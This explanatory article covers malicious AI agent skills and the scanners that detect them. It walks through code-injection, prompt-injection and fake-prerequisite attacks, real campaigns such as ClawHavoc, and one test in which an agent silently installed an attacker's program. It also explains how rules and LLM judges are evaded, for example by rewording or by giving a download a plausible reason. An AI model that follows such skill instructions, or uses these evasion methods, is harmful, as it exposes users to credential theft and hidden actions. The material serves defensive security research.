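# Semantic and behavioural scanners for malicious AI agent skills, and how they complement pattern matching

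## What is an agent skill, and how can one be malicious?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and other files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can open files, run commands and send requests over the network. People write skills for filling in PDF forms, summarising videos, managing calendars and thousands of other jobs, and share them through public marketplaces. Some publishers use skills to spread malware or make an agent act against its user. In response, security companies and academic groups have built scanners. A scanner may check a skill against a list of known malicious strings and code (pattern matching), assess the purpose of its text and code, usually with a language model (semantic analysis), or run it in isolation and monitor its actions (behavioural analysis).

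The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 for its Claude models and published it as an open standard that December. Other coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, now support it.

### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

Every skill must have a file called SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with headings and examples. The folder can also contain scripts (small programs, commonly in Python, shell or JavaScript), reference documents, and static material such as templates.

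An agent loads a skill in stages. Under the open Agent Skills specification, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill at start-up, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). It loads the body of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, when it activates the skill. It loads scripts and reference files only when the task requires them.

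Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation follows a PDF skill through one request. Before the user types anything, the agent has a one-line description of the skill, which extracts text from PDFs and fills in forms. The user then asks for a summary of a PDF. The request matches the description, so the agent reads the instructions in SKILL.md. They refer to a second file about forms, which the agent doesn't open because the task involves no forms. Where instructions call for a script, the agent runs it from the command line and gets back only the output, so the script's code never enters the model's context (the text the model works from).

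The design saves tokens, but it also affects security. The model's context includes a skill's description in every session, even if the user never needs that skill. A script can run without the model reading any of its code, so a cautious model gives little protection against a script whose output looks harmless.

A skill's access depends on where it runs. Anthropic runs skills that developers upload through its API in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, its coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. In a study of skills from two public registries, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges, with very little scrutiny or confirmation. A skill usually has no account or permissions of its own. The agent adds the skill's instructions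 to the material it acts on and runs the skill's scripts as its own commands, and the agent itself runs as the user. According to Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious skill can also act through any online account the agent has already logged into.

An attacker who writes a malicious skill does not need to break in and gain privileges as a conventional intruder would, because the user grants access and privileges by installing the skill. Anthropic advises people to treat installing a skill like installing any other software, and to look for operations that do not match the skill's stated purpose. Much of the work on scanners is an attempt to automate that comparison.

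### Code injection, prompt injection and mixed attacks

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, a large test collection of malicious skills, classify attacks by the place where the harmful part sits.

Code injection puts malicious code in the skill's scripts or in a code block inside SKILL.md. Liu and colleagues describe a real skill called math-calculator, which offered arithmetic but had a script that also opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the user's machine. Guo and colleagues matched the code to a malicious package from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. An attacker had reused that older malware in a skill, changing only the address it contacted.

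Prompt injection puts the harmful part in natural-language text that the agent reads as instructions. An email skill that Liu and colleagues found told the agent to blind-copy a certain outside address on every message with several recipients, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. An attack like this needs no malicious code, because the agent sends the extra copy with the ordinary email function that the user wanted.

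A mixed attack divides the work between instructions and code, so that neither part has to look fully malicious alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cloned PowerPoint skill that is 98.3% identical to the original, with three lines added. Those lines tell the agent to run a backup script on the user's file, and the script, also an addition, silently uploads the file to an outside server. Neither a backup reminder in a document tool nor an upload in a backup script looks especially suspicious. Guo and colleagues define the type more narrowly, requiring that the instructions have the agent prepare something the script then uses. For instance, SKILL.md might have the agent save a settings file containing a web address, and a script might later read that address and send data to it. By this stricter definition, the PowerPoint clone is a borderline case, because its script does the damage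 unaided once the agent starts it.

Within each type, the attacker can choose how deeply to hide the payload. Malicious code can sit in a new script file, at the end of a benign script, or inside one of that script's existing functions. Hostile instructions can take up one to three sentences of an otherwise benign SKILL.md, or hide in comments and invisible characters. They can also shape the whole document, so that the skill's stated purpose is a cover. Guo and colleagues list 15 kinds of harm. Either code or instructions can cause nine of them, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files for ransom. The other six target the agent's own reasoning (replacing its role, redirecting its goal, biasing its answers), and only instructions can cause them.

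### Social engineering and the fake prerequisite

Social engineering means persuading someone to do something harmful by making it look legitimate. A classic example is a phishing email that appears to come from the IT department and urges the recipient to install an update. A skill can contain the same trick, but its first reader is usually an agent.

Suppose a skill offers to summarise YouTube videos. Its name and description are accurate, and its instructions for getting a transcript and condensing it are sensible. But in a "Prerequisites" section above those instructions, an attacker falsely claims that the skill needs a small helper program, and tells the reader to download it from an outside address and run it before continuing. The attacker controls what that address delivers, and the program steals passwords.

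This is the fake prerequisite, and it is hard to detect because the skill's folder contains no malware. The harmful program is hosted elsewhere, and the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the published skill. Unit 42 describes campaigns that routed victims through public text-sharing pages for this purpose. The request also looks ordinary, since many legitimate skills install helpers, run shell commands or request access tokens, as Guo and colleagues point out. The video skill is suspicious because summarising videos does not require that program, and nothing connects the address to the maker of any known tool.

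An attacker can persuade either the agent or the user. The agent meets the prerequisite while working on its user's request, so the attacker can describe a harmful action as progress on that task. Guo and colleagues observe that credential access is presented as "authentication setup" and file collection as "context synchronization". If the agent is persuaded, it downloads and runs the program itself, and the user may never know.

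If the agent does not install the program itself, it may ask the user to do so, and the request then comes from an assistant the user trusts. Trend Micro, a security company, saw both outcomes when it examined 39 skills that demanded a fake command-line tool. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, the agent recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install a "driver". Trend Micro gives no number of trials, and newer models have since replaced both, so the comparison shows little more than that the outcome can depend on the model. Even after installation, the attack on a Mac needed the user to enter their password in a fake dialogue box and then grant permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, though some users of the agent might have granted that permission already.

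The fake prerequisite fits badly into the three attack types. It is text that an agent reads as instructions, which makes it prompt injection, and Guo and colleagues use one (in a skill posing as a Google Workspace connector) as their example of prompt injection. They report that prompt injection is nearly absent among the malicious skills they collected in the wild and code injection accounts for the large majority. Yet 86.3% of those skills rely on a fake prerequisite. The skills seem to have been labelled by the malware at the end of the chain rather than by the text that leads to it. A scanner's score on "prompt injection" is therefore a poor guide to its performance on fake prerequisites, and it is safer to treat them as a separate category.

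### What researchers have found in the wild

Much of the evidence about real attacks comes from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant formerly known as Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks, published an audit in February 2026 of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

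The ClawHavoc skills worked like the video skill above. Of these, 57 posed as YouTube utilities, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Each had a professional-looking page with a "Prerequisites" section. Windows users received an archive containing a trojan that records keystrokes, with a password that kept automated antivirus checkers from opening it. Mac users received a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command fetched Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

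Six of the 341 skills were not part of the campaign. Three used a fake authentication tool, delivered in much the same way. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180 that opened whenever someone ran a search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, with fake security scanners among the new disguises. Attackers kept using the method after the first round of removals. Unit 42 found two skills for users of the charting service TradingView, published on 17 May 2026, that had the same prerequisite section and the same detour through a text-sharing page. They used a new server and delivered a different stealer.

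In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index skills from public code repositories. They ran the suspicious ones in isolation, reviewed the results by hand, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. This is a lower bound, since a short test run misses harmful code that lies dormant. One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 (54.1%) and produced its skills from a template. Each impersonated a different brand and included an assurance that credentials would stay private, while the installation step fetched and ran a remote script.

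Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate vulnerabilities in the 157 skills and located 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, against 8.5% in executable code. SKILL.md can hold shell commands as well as prose, so finding a vulnerability there doesn't show that it consists of persuasive language. Of the 532 vulnerabilities in SKILL.md files, at most 209 can be instruction-level techniques, such as overriding the user or concealing an action, because the whole dataset contains only 209 of those. The remaining 323 or more must be of other kinds, such as commands that download and run a script. A scanner that ignores SKILL.md would miss most of the vulnerabilities, but one that reads it could catch many of them by looking for commands.

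In the same data, Liu and colleagues found 110 skills that executed remote scripts without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 that tried to override the instructions without executing remote scripts, and only eight that did both. Theft through downloaded code was much more common than subversion of the agent, at least among the skills this method could confirm.

Guo and colleagues assembled a larger but even less varied set of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. A fake prerequisite appears in 607 of them (86.3%), and two accounts published 569 (81%). In the abstract, Guo and colleagues attribute this concentration to a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, but in their detailed analysis they assign only 247 skills (35%) to cryptocurrency theft, so the abstract overstates the case. Some of the concentration also comes from how they searched. They began with publicly reported incidents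 and then gathered other skills by the same accounts, which favours large, known campaigns. The set is good evidence of what those campaigns looked like, but not of how common malicious skills are or what share of undiscovered attacks uses some other method.

Twelve of the 703 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or order of instructions. One recast the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", included a script to rewrite its stated purpose, and instructed it to collect other agents' prompts and spread. Another opened with a mandatory policy that forbade the agent from explaining its actions and routed everything it did through the command line. Guo and colleagues see no counterpart to these attacks in older package malware, because packages have no agent whose purpose could be rewritten.

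Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ by a factor of about 100. Koi found that they made up 12% of ClawHub in its first audit and a little under 8% in its update. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Guo and colleagues cite the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%. Liu and colleagues found 0.16%, but they studied different registries and used a demanding standard of proof. These figures probably do not contradict one another, because the share depends heavily on the week, the site and how much evidence a researcher requires before calling a skill malicious. A single campaign can add hundreds of skills to a young marketplace within days. All the figures count skills rather than installations, so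 they do not show how often users ran a malicious one. The marketplaces have also grown much larger since researchers made these estimates. Guo and colleagues put SkillsMP at over 1.6 million skills and ClawHub at over 64,000.

### Four measures of a scanner

Studies of scanners report results with four measures. As an invented example, suppose someone tests a scanner on 1,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious.

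| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign skills | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious: the scanner raised 125 alarms and 80 were right, which gives 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

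F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 71%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a scanner cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing.

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of skills in the test as well as on the scanner. If the same scanner, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, checked a marketplace of 100,000 skills in which 160 were malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues found, it would flag 128 malicious skills and 4,992 benign ones. Its precision would fall to 2.5%, meaning that 39 of every 40 alarms would be false. About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious (3,944, against 4,000 benign), a far larger share than in any marketplace in the studies above, so a precision figure from it does not apply to those marketplaces.

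A scanner's recall depends on which attacks the test contains, but not on the number of benign skills. Guo and colleagues found that one scanner's recall on their whole collection differed by 66 percentage points from its recall on the 703 wild skills alone.

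## What does pattern matching catch, and what does it miss?

Pattern matching ranges from comparing whole files with known malware to tracing how data moves through a program. These techniques all work without running the skill, so researchers also call them static analysis. They differ mainly in how much an attacker has to change to escape them. The fake prerequisite in the video-summary skill is hard for all of them to catch, because the harmful program is not in the skill's folder.

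### From file hashes to dataflow analysis

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash. A scanner computes the hash of each file in a skill and looks it up in a database of known malware. According to its *Architecture* page, Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner can do this for binary files through VirusTotal, an online malware database.

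A hash match is close to proof, but a hash only catches exact copies. Copies are common among malicious skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six scanners on skills from several public test sets. Removing duplicates before the comparison cut the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench to 193. Once somebody had reported one copy, a hash lookup could have caught many of the others. It would not catch the video skill on its first day, because nobody has reported its SKILL.md and the folder contains no password stealer to hash.

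A regular expression describes a family of strings instead of one exact file. Liu and colleagues used one that matches any line that downloads something with `curl` and passes it to a shell, the program that executes typed commands. Another matches "ignore" or "disregard" followed by a word such as "previous" or "safety". These patterns still match after an attacker changes the web address or renames the skill.

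The regular expression for `curl` catches the video skill if SKILL.md prints the download command in full, but it has nothing to match if the file only asks the reader to download a program and run it. Yang, Ying and colleagues reproduce a real skill that avoids printing the command, lost-bitcoin-10lil. Its instructions described a utility called openclaw-agent as necessary for its analysis and gave installation steps that contained no command, much as the ClawHavoc skills did.

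YARA is a rule language from malware research. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) describes its rules as combinations of text strings, byte sequences, regular expressions and Boolean conditions. A YARA rule could fire only when a SKILL.md contains the heading "Prerequisites", a link to a text-sharing site and the words "extract using pass". It would catch many copies of the ClawHavoc skills without flagging most legitimate installation instructions. But someone has to see the campaign before writing the rule, and the attacker can then reword the text.

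*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) shows how little rewording it takes to evade a pattern. One of Cisco's YARA rules looks for coercive instructions but matches only set phrases such as "sidenote required". It missed test attacks that made the same kind of demand in other words, for instance that every read "MUST first read" the user's private login key. These attacks were descriptions of external tools that an agent connects to, not skills, but a paraphrase in SKILL.md would evade the rule in the same way.

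Rules sometimes catch a fake prerequisite. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* ran eight scanners, with any language-model features switched off, against three real skills from one campaign. Two required a fake command-line tool, and the third required a fake "trading agent". Agentvet flagged all three because of shell commands, encoded text and suspicious web addresses. Cisco's scanner flagged none. Three skills from one campaign are far too few to rank the scanners, but they show that a rule can work when the attacker leaves a command or a suspicious address in the text.

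Syntax-tree checks apply only to code. A parser breaks a script into its functions, calls and arguments, which resolves some ambiguities that a text search can't. In Python, `re.compile()` prepares a regular expression and is harmless, while the built-in `compile()` turns text into executable code. Both contain the string `compile(`, but the syntax tree shows that the first is a call to a function in the `re` module. Each programming language needs its own parser, and Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation lists this kind of analysis for Python files only. Cisco calls the component "behavioral", although it doesn't run the skill. The video skill has no scripts, so these checks don't apply to it.

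Dataflow analysis follows a value through a program from a source to a sink, such as a network request. Suppose one line of a script reads a file of cloud passwords, another encodes the contents, and a third sends a message to a web server. Each line is ordinary by itself, but it is suspicious that the same data passes through all three, and renaming the variables or moving the lines apart does not hide that. For the video skill, dataflow analysis would find no path from the user's passwords to the network, because the theft happens inside a program that the scanner doesn't have. If SKILL.md includes the full download command, a tool that analyses shell pipelines could still trace the downloaded script into the shell.

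### SkillsMetric

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that combines several of these techniques and analyses each skill in five stages. The paper reports results separately for 16 types of attack.

| Stage | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern density | Matches for more than 50 regular expressions, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
| 2. Statistical anomaly | Byte patterns typical of encoded or encrypted data, compared with benign skills | 0.20 |
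| 3. Dataflow | Paths that take sensitive data through a transformation to an output | 0.30 |
| 4. Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of security-relevant code libraries | 0.15 |
| 5. Capability mismatch | Differences between what SKILL.md declares and what the code does | 0.10 |

The total score is

S = 0.15 s₁ + 0.20 s₂ + 0.30 s₃ + 0.15 s₄ + 0.10 s₅ + bonus,

where each s is a stage's score from 0 to 100. The weights add up to 0.90, and the interaction bonus supplies the last 10 points. It adds 5 points when two independent stages respond to the same skill and 10 when three or more do. Stage 2 does not count towards the bonus, because encoded data usually sets off stage 1 as well.

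For example, a hypothetical script might read credentials, encode them and send them out. This complete path gives stage 3 its maximum score of 100, which adds 30 points to the total. If stage 1 scores 40 and stage 4 scores 60, they add 6 and 9 points. Because the script triggered three independent stages, it also gets a 10-point bonus, for a total of 55.

SkillsMetric flags any skill that scores 25 points or more. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at 138,133 real skills. Of these, 95% scored below 16.8, and 1.75% scored high enough to be flagged.

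Only stage 3 has enough weight to reach the 25-point threshold alone. Stage 1, which holds the regular expressions, can contribute at most 15 points. The scanner therefore won't flag a SKILL.md, however many suspicious phrases it contains, unless another stage also adds points, and most of the other stages look for code or encoded data.

For the test, Chen and colleagues built 266 malicious skills. They made 199 by inserting attacks into real benign skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 aimed at particular attack types, including social engineering. The table shows 11 of the 16 attack types, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

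| Attack type | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Steganography (code hidden in other data) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| Social engineering | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Persistence backdoor | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Running a supplied binary program | 8 of 19 | 42% |
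| Running a remote script | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Tampering with the environment | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Host destruction | 0 of 11 | 0% |

The scanner detects data exfiltration well because its most heavily weighted stage checks for paths that read a secret and send it away.

Host destruction means deleting the user's files or ruining their permissions. The constructed attacks did this with standard library calls that any clean-up script might use. They sent nothing over the network, encoded nothing and imported nothing unusual, so no stage flagged them. Chen and colleagues could have added a rule for deletion commands, but they judged these too common in honest skills. Eleven samples would normally be too few to trust a detection rate of exactly zero, but here the explanation for the misses is stronger evidence than the count.

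The scanner caught five of the twelve prompt injections (42%), but according to Chen and colleagues, those five contained code blocks, and the code set off the pattern stage. Pattern density is worth 15 points at most, so another stage must also have contributed, though they don't say which. Either way, the scanner was responding to code that happened to accompany the injection. An attacker who wrote the same instruction as an ordinary sentence would have given it almost nothing to score. The 42% is also imprecise, because five out of twelve is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 70%.

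Yang, Ying and colleagues got a similar result in a somewhat larger test. With its language model switched off, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of 93 malicious skills that express their attacks mostly in natural language.

The figure for social engineering, two out of three, is based on too few skills to carry any weight. One more miss would have halved it, and Chen and colleagues do not describe the three skills, so readers cannot tell whether they resemble a fake prerequisite. The rate for remote scripts is probably a better guide to that attack, because most fake prerequisites involve downloading and running something. SkillsMetric caught 28% of remote scripts. A likely reason for the low rate is that its dataflow stage looks for secrets being sent out, not harmful material coming in.

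Over all 266 skills the scanner's recall was 62%, and in a single run at the threshold of 25 its precision was 63%. The F1 for the single run was 62.9%, but the abstract reports 73.4% from cross-validation, in which the data are split and tested in parts. Someone using the default threshold should expect an F1 nearer the lower figure, and perhaps below it, because Chen and colleagues partly tested the scanner on data they had used to tune it. They set the weights by hand after seeing how each stage responded to the benign and malicious samples. The scores rank skills well, with a randomly chosen malicious skill scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 93% of the time. Many malicious skills therefore score above most benign ones but still fall short of 25.

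### Why rules miss attacks

SkillsMetric's blind spots could have been specific to its design. Yang, Ying and colleagues looked more widely for causes by examining every malicious skill that any of four scanners missed when using rules alone. The scanners had 1,935 misses in total, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it. ClawHub's own rule engine, which blocked only 7% of the malicious skills, accounted for 820 of those misses.

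In 58% of the misses, the scanner had no rule for the behaviour, or its rule did not match the way the attacker had written it. For example, a weather skill added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log into the user's machine. Cisco's scanner had no rule for that, although another scanner in the study did. These gaps are the easiest to fix, by adding or correcting one rule at a time.

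Another 25%, including the lost-bitcoin skill, were natural-language instructions with no command that a rule could match. More rules would help less here, because a request to install a program can be worded in an almost unlimited number of ways, without the fixed grammar of a command.

In a further 16%, the scanner detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. Raising the rating would block more malicious skills, but it could also block many benign ones. For example, one scanner flagged an upload of customer data as undeclared network access, at medium severity. The same rule fired on 48% of all the malicious skills in the study and 29% of the benign ones.

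### False alarms

A rule can flag a benign skill either because it matches text that involves no risky operation, or because it correctly identifies a risky operation that the skill has a good reason to perform.

Liu and colleagues reviewed the false alarms from Cisco's scanner and found that many came from rules matching harmless code or text. The rule for code injection matched any call to `compile()`, including the harmless one in `re.compile()`. The rules also treated documentation and test files like working code. A manual page that showed how to send a password to a web service counted as a leaked credential, and so did a placeholder, "test-key-123", in a test file. An import statement for a standard web library counted as an attempt to send data out. Standard clean-up commands for Docker, a tool for packaging software, set off the alarm for destructive operations. SkillsMetric has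 no rule for deletion, so it avoids false alarms of this last kind but misses every attack that deletes files.

Pattern matching has particular trouble with security tools. A skill that teaches an agent to recognise malware has to list the commands malware uses, and a rule will match that list just as it would match an attack. In an analysis on ramimac.me, AI agents checked the five skills that each of the eight scanners ranked as most dangerous, 40 results in all, and judged none of them malicious. Nine were plain errors. In the other 31, the scanner had found real risky patterns with a legitimate purpose, and many of those skills were malware scanners or security auditors. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing among the real skills that scored highest on SkillsMetric.

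Legitimate skills most often set off alarms by using a password or access key. Many skills read a key from the user's settings and send it to an online service so that the service can identify who is making the request. Yang, Ying and colleagues give the example of clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. A scanner blocked it for sending its key to the company that had issued the key. For scanners that use only rules, about 48% of the findings they reviewed behind wrongly blocked skills involved access to credentials or local settings.

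*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research, reports an even stronger concentration of findings in a few rules. A scan of the library produced 34 critical findings, 28 of them from three rules that fire when a package both reads a setting and contacts the network. The library's maintainers regard these as false alarms. They have an interest in saying so, but other researchers found a similar pattern.

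Dataflow analysis can establish that a key travels from the settings file to the network, which a text search cannot do. But the honest skill and the one that steals the key both contain that path. Telling them apart requires knowing who owns the destination address and whether the skill needs to contact it to do its job, which the path does not show.

Installation commands cause a similar difficulty. Many reputable software projects tell users to download and run a script with a single command. Yang, Ying and colleagues note that a scanner flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a widely used tool for managing programming software. A rule strict enough to catch every fake prerequisite that includes such a command would also reject many real prerequisites.

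Overall false alarm rates vary widely between scanners. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, ran two rule-based scanners on 1,500 benign skill files. One flagged 50.4% of them and the other 17.4%. In the study by Yang, Ying and colleagues, the rule-based scanner with the best recall, skillscan-security, caught 85% of malicious skills but also blocked half of the benign ones.

Malicious skills are rare on real registries, so rates like these result in very low precision. Liu and colleagues put the precision of Cisco's scanner at no more than 1.1%, even assuming it flagged every skill they confirmed as malicious. This figure is probably too low, because it counts every unconfirmed skill as benign. When they reviewed 413 suspicious skills that their test runs had not confirmed, they judged 93% to be dormant malware and 5% to be legitimate security tools.

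When Truong-Le and colleagues ran two rule-based tools written for software in general on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, both tools raised more alerts on average for the benign skills, so a higher alert count was not a sign of malice. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor averaged 11.7 alerts per benign skill and 6.3 per malicious one. A collection of YARA rules averaged 105.8 and 60.1.

The benign skills looked worse, but a few extreme cases explain much of the gap, including one benign skill that set off 814 YARA alerts. The medians are nearly equal, at 55 for benign and 54.5 for malicious skills under YARA, and 1 and 2 under Microsoft's tool. The alert count therefore gives almost no evidence either way about whether a skill is malicious. It may partly reflect size, since a large, well-documented skill has more text for rules to match. SkillsMetric divides its pattern matches by length,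 which should remove some of this effect.

### The case for patterns

People still use rules despite these error rates, partly because rules are fast. SkillsMetric scored about 142 skills per second, so it could get through its 138,133 real skills in around 16 minutes, although it looked only at their SKILL.md files. Yang, Ying and colleagues timed four scanners in rule-only mode. Three took between 0.05 and 4 seconds per skill, and skillscan-security took 25. Scanners that used a language model took between 20 and 271 seconds.

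Rules also cost almost nothing to run, but this advantage is shrinking. In the same study, checking one skill with a language model cost between $0.0004 and $0.55, depending on the scanner and the model. At those rates, checking the 85,130 skills that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected from ClawHub would cost between $34 and $47,000, and a marketplace that is content with a small model could afford to check them all.

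I think repeatability is the stronger argument, especially for a marketplace that has to justify its decisions. The same rules applied to the same files give the same verdict every time. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran each of four language-model scanners three times on identical skills. Depending on the scanner and the test set, between 1% and 64% of the skills did not get the same verdict in all three runs. A publisher has reason to complain if a skill fails one day and passes the next, and a developer who edits such a scanner can't easily tell whether the edit or chance changed the result. But repeatability also helps attackers, who can run an open-source scanner on their own machines and reword a skill until it passes, knowing that the marketplace will get the same result if it uses the same version and settings.

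Finally, a reviewer can check what a rule has found. Cisco's scanner attaches a category, a severity and a location to each finding, and SkillsMetric's score breaks down into the points from each stage. A reviewer can open the flagged line and see within seconds that a "destructive command" only clears Docker's cache. Deciding whether a skill needs a program listed in its prerequisites takes longer, because the reviewer has to compare the program with the skill's stated purpose.

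## How does a semantic scanner judge what a skill's text means?

A semantic scanner tries to automate a slow part of human review, which is checking whether each action a skill requests serves its stated purpose. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) gives the example of shell access, which a software deployment tool may well need but a recipe finder does not. A rule that matches requests for shell access has to flag both skills or neither, but a language model can read each skill's description alongside the request and treat the two differently.

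Most semantic scanners use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a skill and returns a verdict. They differ in how much of the skill the model reads, how many questions it answers, and how much code analysis the scanner runs first.

### Comparing actions with the stated purpose

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, make the comparison explicit. Their scanner first runs fixed rules and code analysis over all of a skill's files and lists the security-relevant behaviours, with the text or code behind each one. A language model then reads SKILL.md and writes a short specification,

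P = (g, C),

where g is the skill's declared goal and C is the set of capabilities that such a goal would reasonably require. For a deployment skill, C might include running commands and using the network. For a document formatter it would include neither. Finally, the model goes through the listed behaviours and considers whether the goal requires them, whether anything in the files supports an innocent explanation, and how much harm they could do, alone or together.

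Ou and colleagues also tested the scanner without the step that works out the skill's purpose, using 2,863 malicious and 1,643 benign skills from SkillTrustBench, a public test set. The full scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills, and the reduced version caught 29%. F1 fell from 0.966 to 0.451. The false-positive rate also fell, from 5% to 0.2%, even though the model no longer had a list of justified capabilities. Without a purpose to compare the behaviours against, it called most skills benign. The model was small and meant to run on local hardware. A stronger one might lose less, because it could infer the purpose without a separate step.

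A mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour doesn't prove malice. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared what skills declare with what they do, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities such as reading files or sending data. They counted a mismatch when a skill used a capability it hadn't declared or declared one it never used. Of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, 80% had at least one mismatch. Wu and colleagues attributed 81% of the mismatches they labelled to causes other than malice, mostly developers' oversights. The exact split is uncertain because the labels came from rules and a language model, and nobody checked the judgments of intent by hand.

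The kind of mismatches matters more than how many there are. By the same labels, 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent through instructions were adversarial, compared with 10% of undeclared file operations. A scanner therefore has to consider why a skill does something unexpected.

### The fake prerequisite, step by step

Suppose lines 12 and 13 of the video-summary skill contain instructions to download a "transcript helper" from an outside address and run it before continuing. An LLM judge could handle the skill as follows.

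The scanner first identifies the skill's purpose. The name, the description and most of the instructions indicate that the skill summarises YouTube videos, so it should need to contact YouTube, process text and perhaps save a file.

It then lists the requested actions with their line numbers: download a program (line 12), run it (line 13), fetch a transcript (line 20) and write a summary (line 26).

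The scanner then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. Fetching and summarising follow directly from that purpose. The download is less clear, because some video skills do need a helper program, but it helps to check whether the later steps use it. Here they fetch the transcript without the helper, so the skill would work just as well if nobody installed it.

The judge should also assess who benefits and what the skill conceals. The user gains nothing from an unused program, while whoever controls the address can run code on the user's machine. The skill does not name the helper's developer or explain what the helper does. It would be more suspicious if the download were a password-protected archive, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. The judge should also check for evidence in the skill's favour, such as a link to the official page of a well-known project, but this skill has none.

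The judge classifies the skill as malicious and quotes lines 12 and 13. Its stated reason is that the skill requires an unidentified program that its instructions never use.

The quotation lets a reviewer check the verdict quickly. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) automatically discards any finding whose quoted text does not appear in the skill. This removes findings based on invented quotations, but not those that misread real ones. Quotations also show when a scanner has flagged a malicious skill for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's tests, Cisco's scanner, using a language model, flagged all 165 skills that contained an inserted attack, but by the paper's estimate it identified the attack itself in only about 79% of them.

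In the video example, the judge flags the skill without examining the password stealer, because the skill has no good reason for the download. An attacker can make the skill harder to catch by supplying one. A video converter whose later steps actually used the helper would pass most of the comparison. Ou and colleagues saw this kind of error when they ran their scanner on 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. It missed 26% of them, mainly skills whose risky behaviour appeared to fit their declared function.

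*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a real skill that posed as a coding agent working with several developer tools. It asked users to download a "driver package", which software that connects to other tools might plausibly need. But the setup section also contained an encoded command that fetched and ran a program from a bare IP address, which gave a scanner something more definite to find.

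### One prompt over the whole skill

The simplest design puts the whole skill into one prompt and asks a model for a verdict. Liu and colleagues used a narrow version of this for part of their work. They gave GPT-5.2 the text of SKILL.md and asked three yes-or-no questions, with evidence required for each answer: whether the skill tries to override earlier instructions, hides instructions, or uses coercive language to push the agent towards unsafe actions. Answers to such narrow questions are easy to check, but none of the three concerns the skill's purpose, so a malicious prerequisite that is politely worded and in plain view could get three noes.

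Mecca and colleagues use a broader prompt. One model reads the whole package, reasons about the workflow it is meant to support, and reports anything that could take the agent beyond that workflow or the user's permission. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scanner found all 345 attacks in two test sets, 165 from the public collection Skill-Inject and 180 that they generated.

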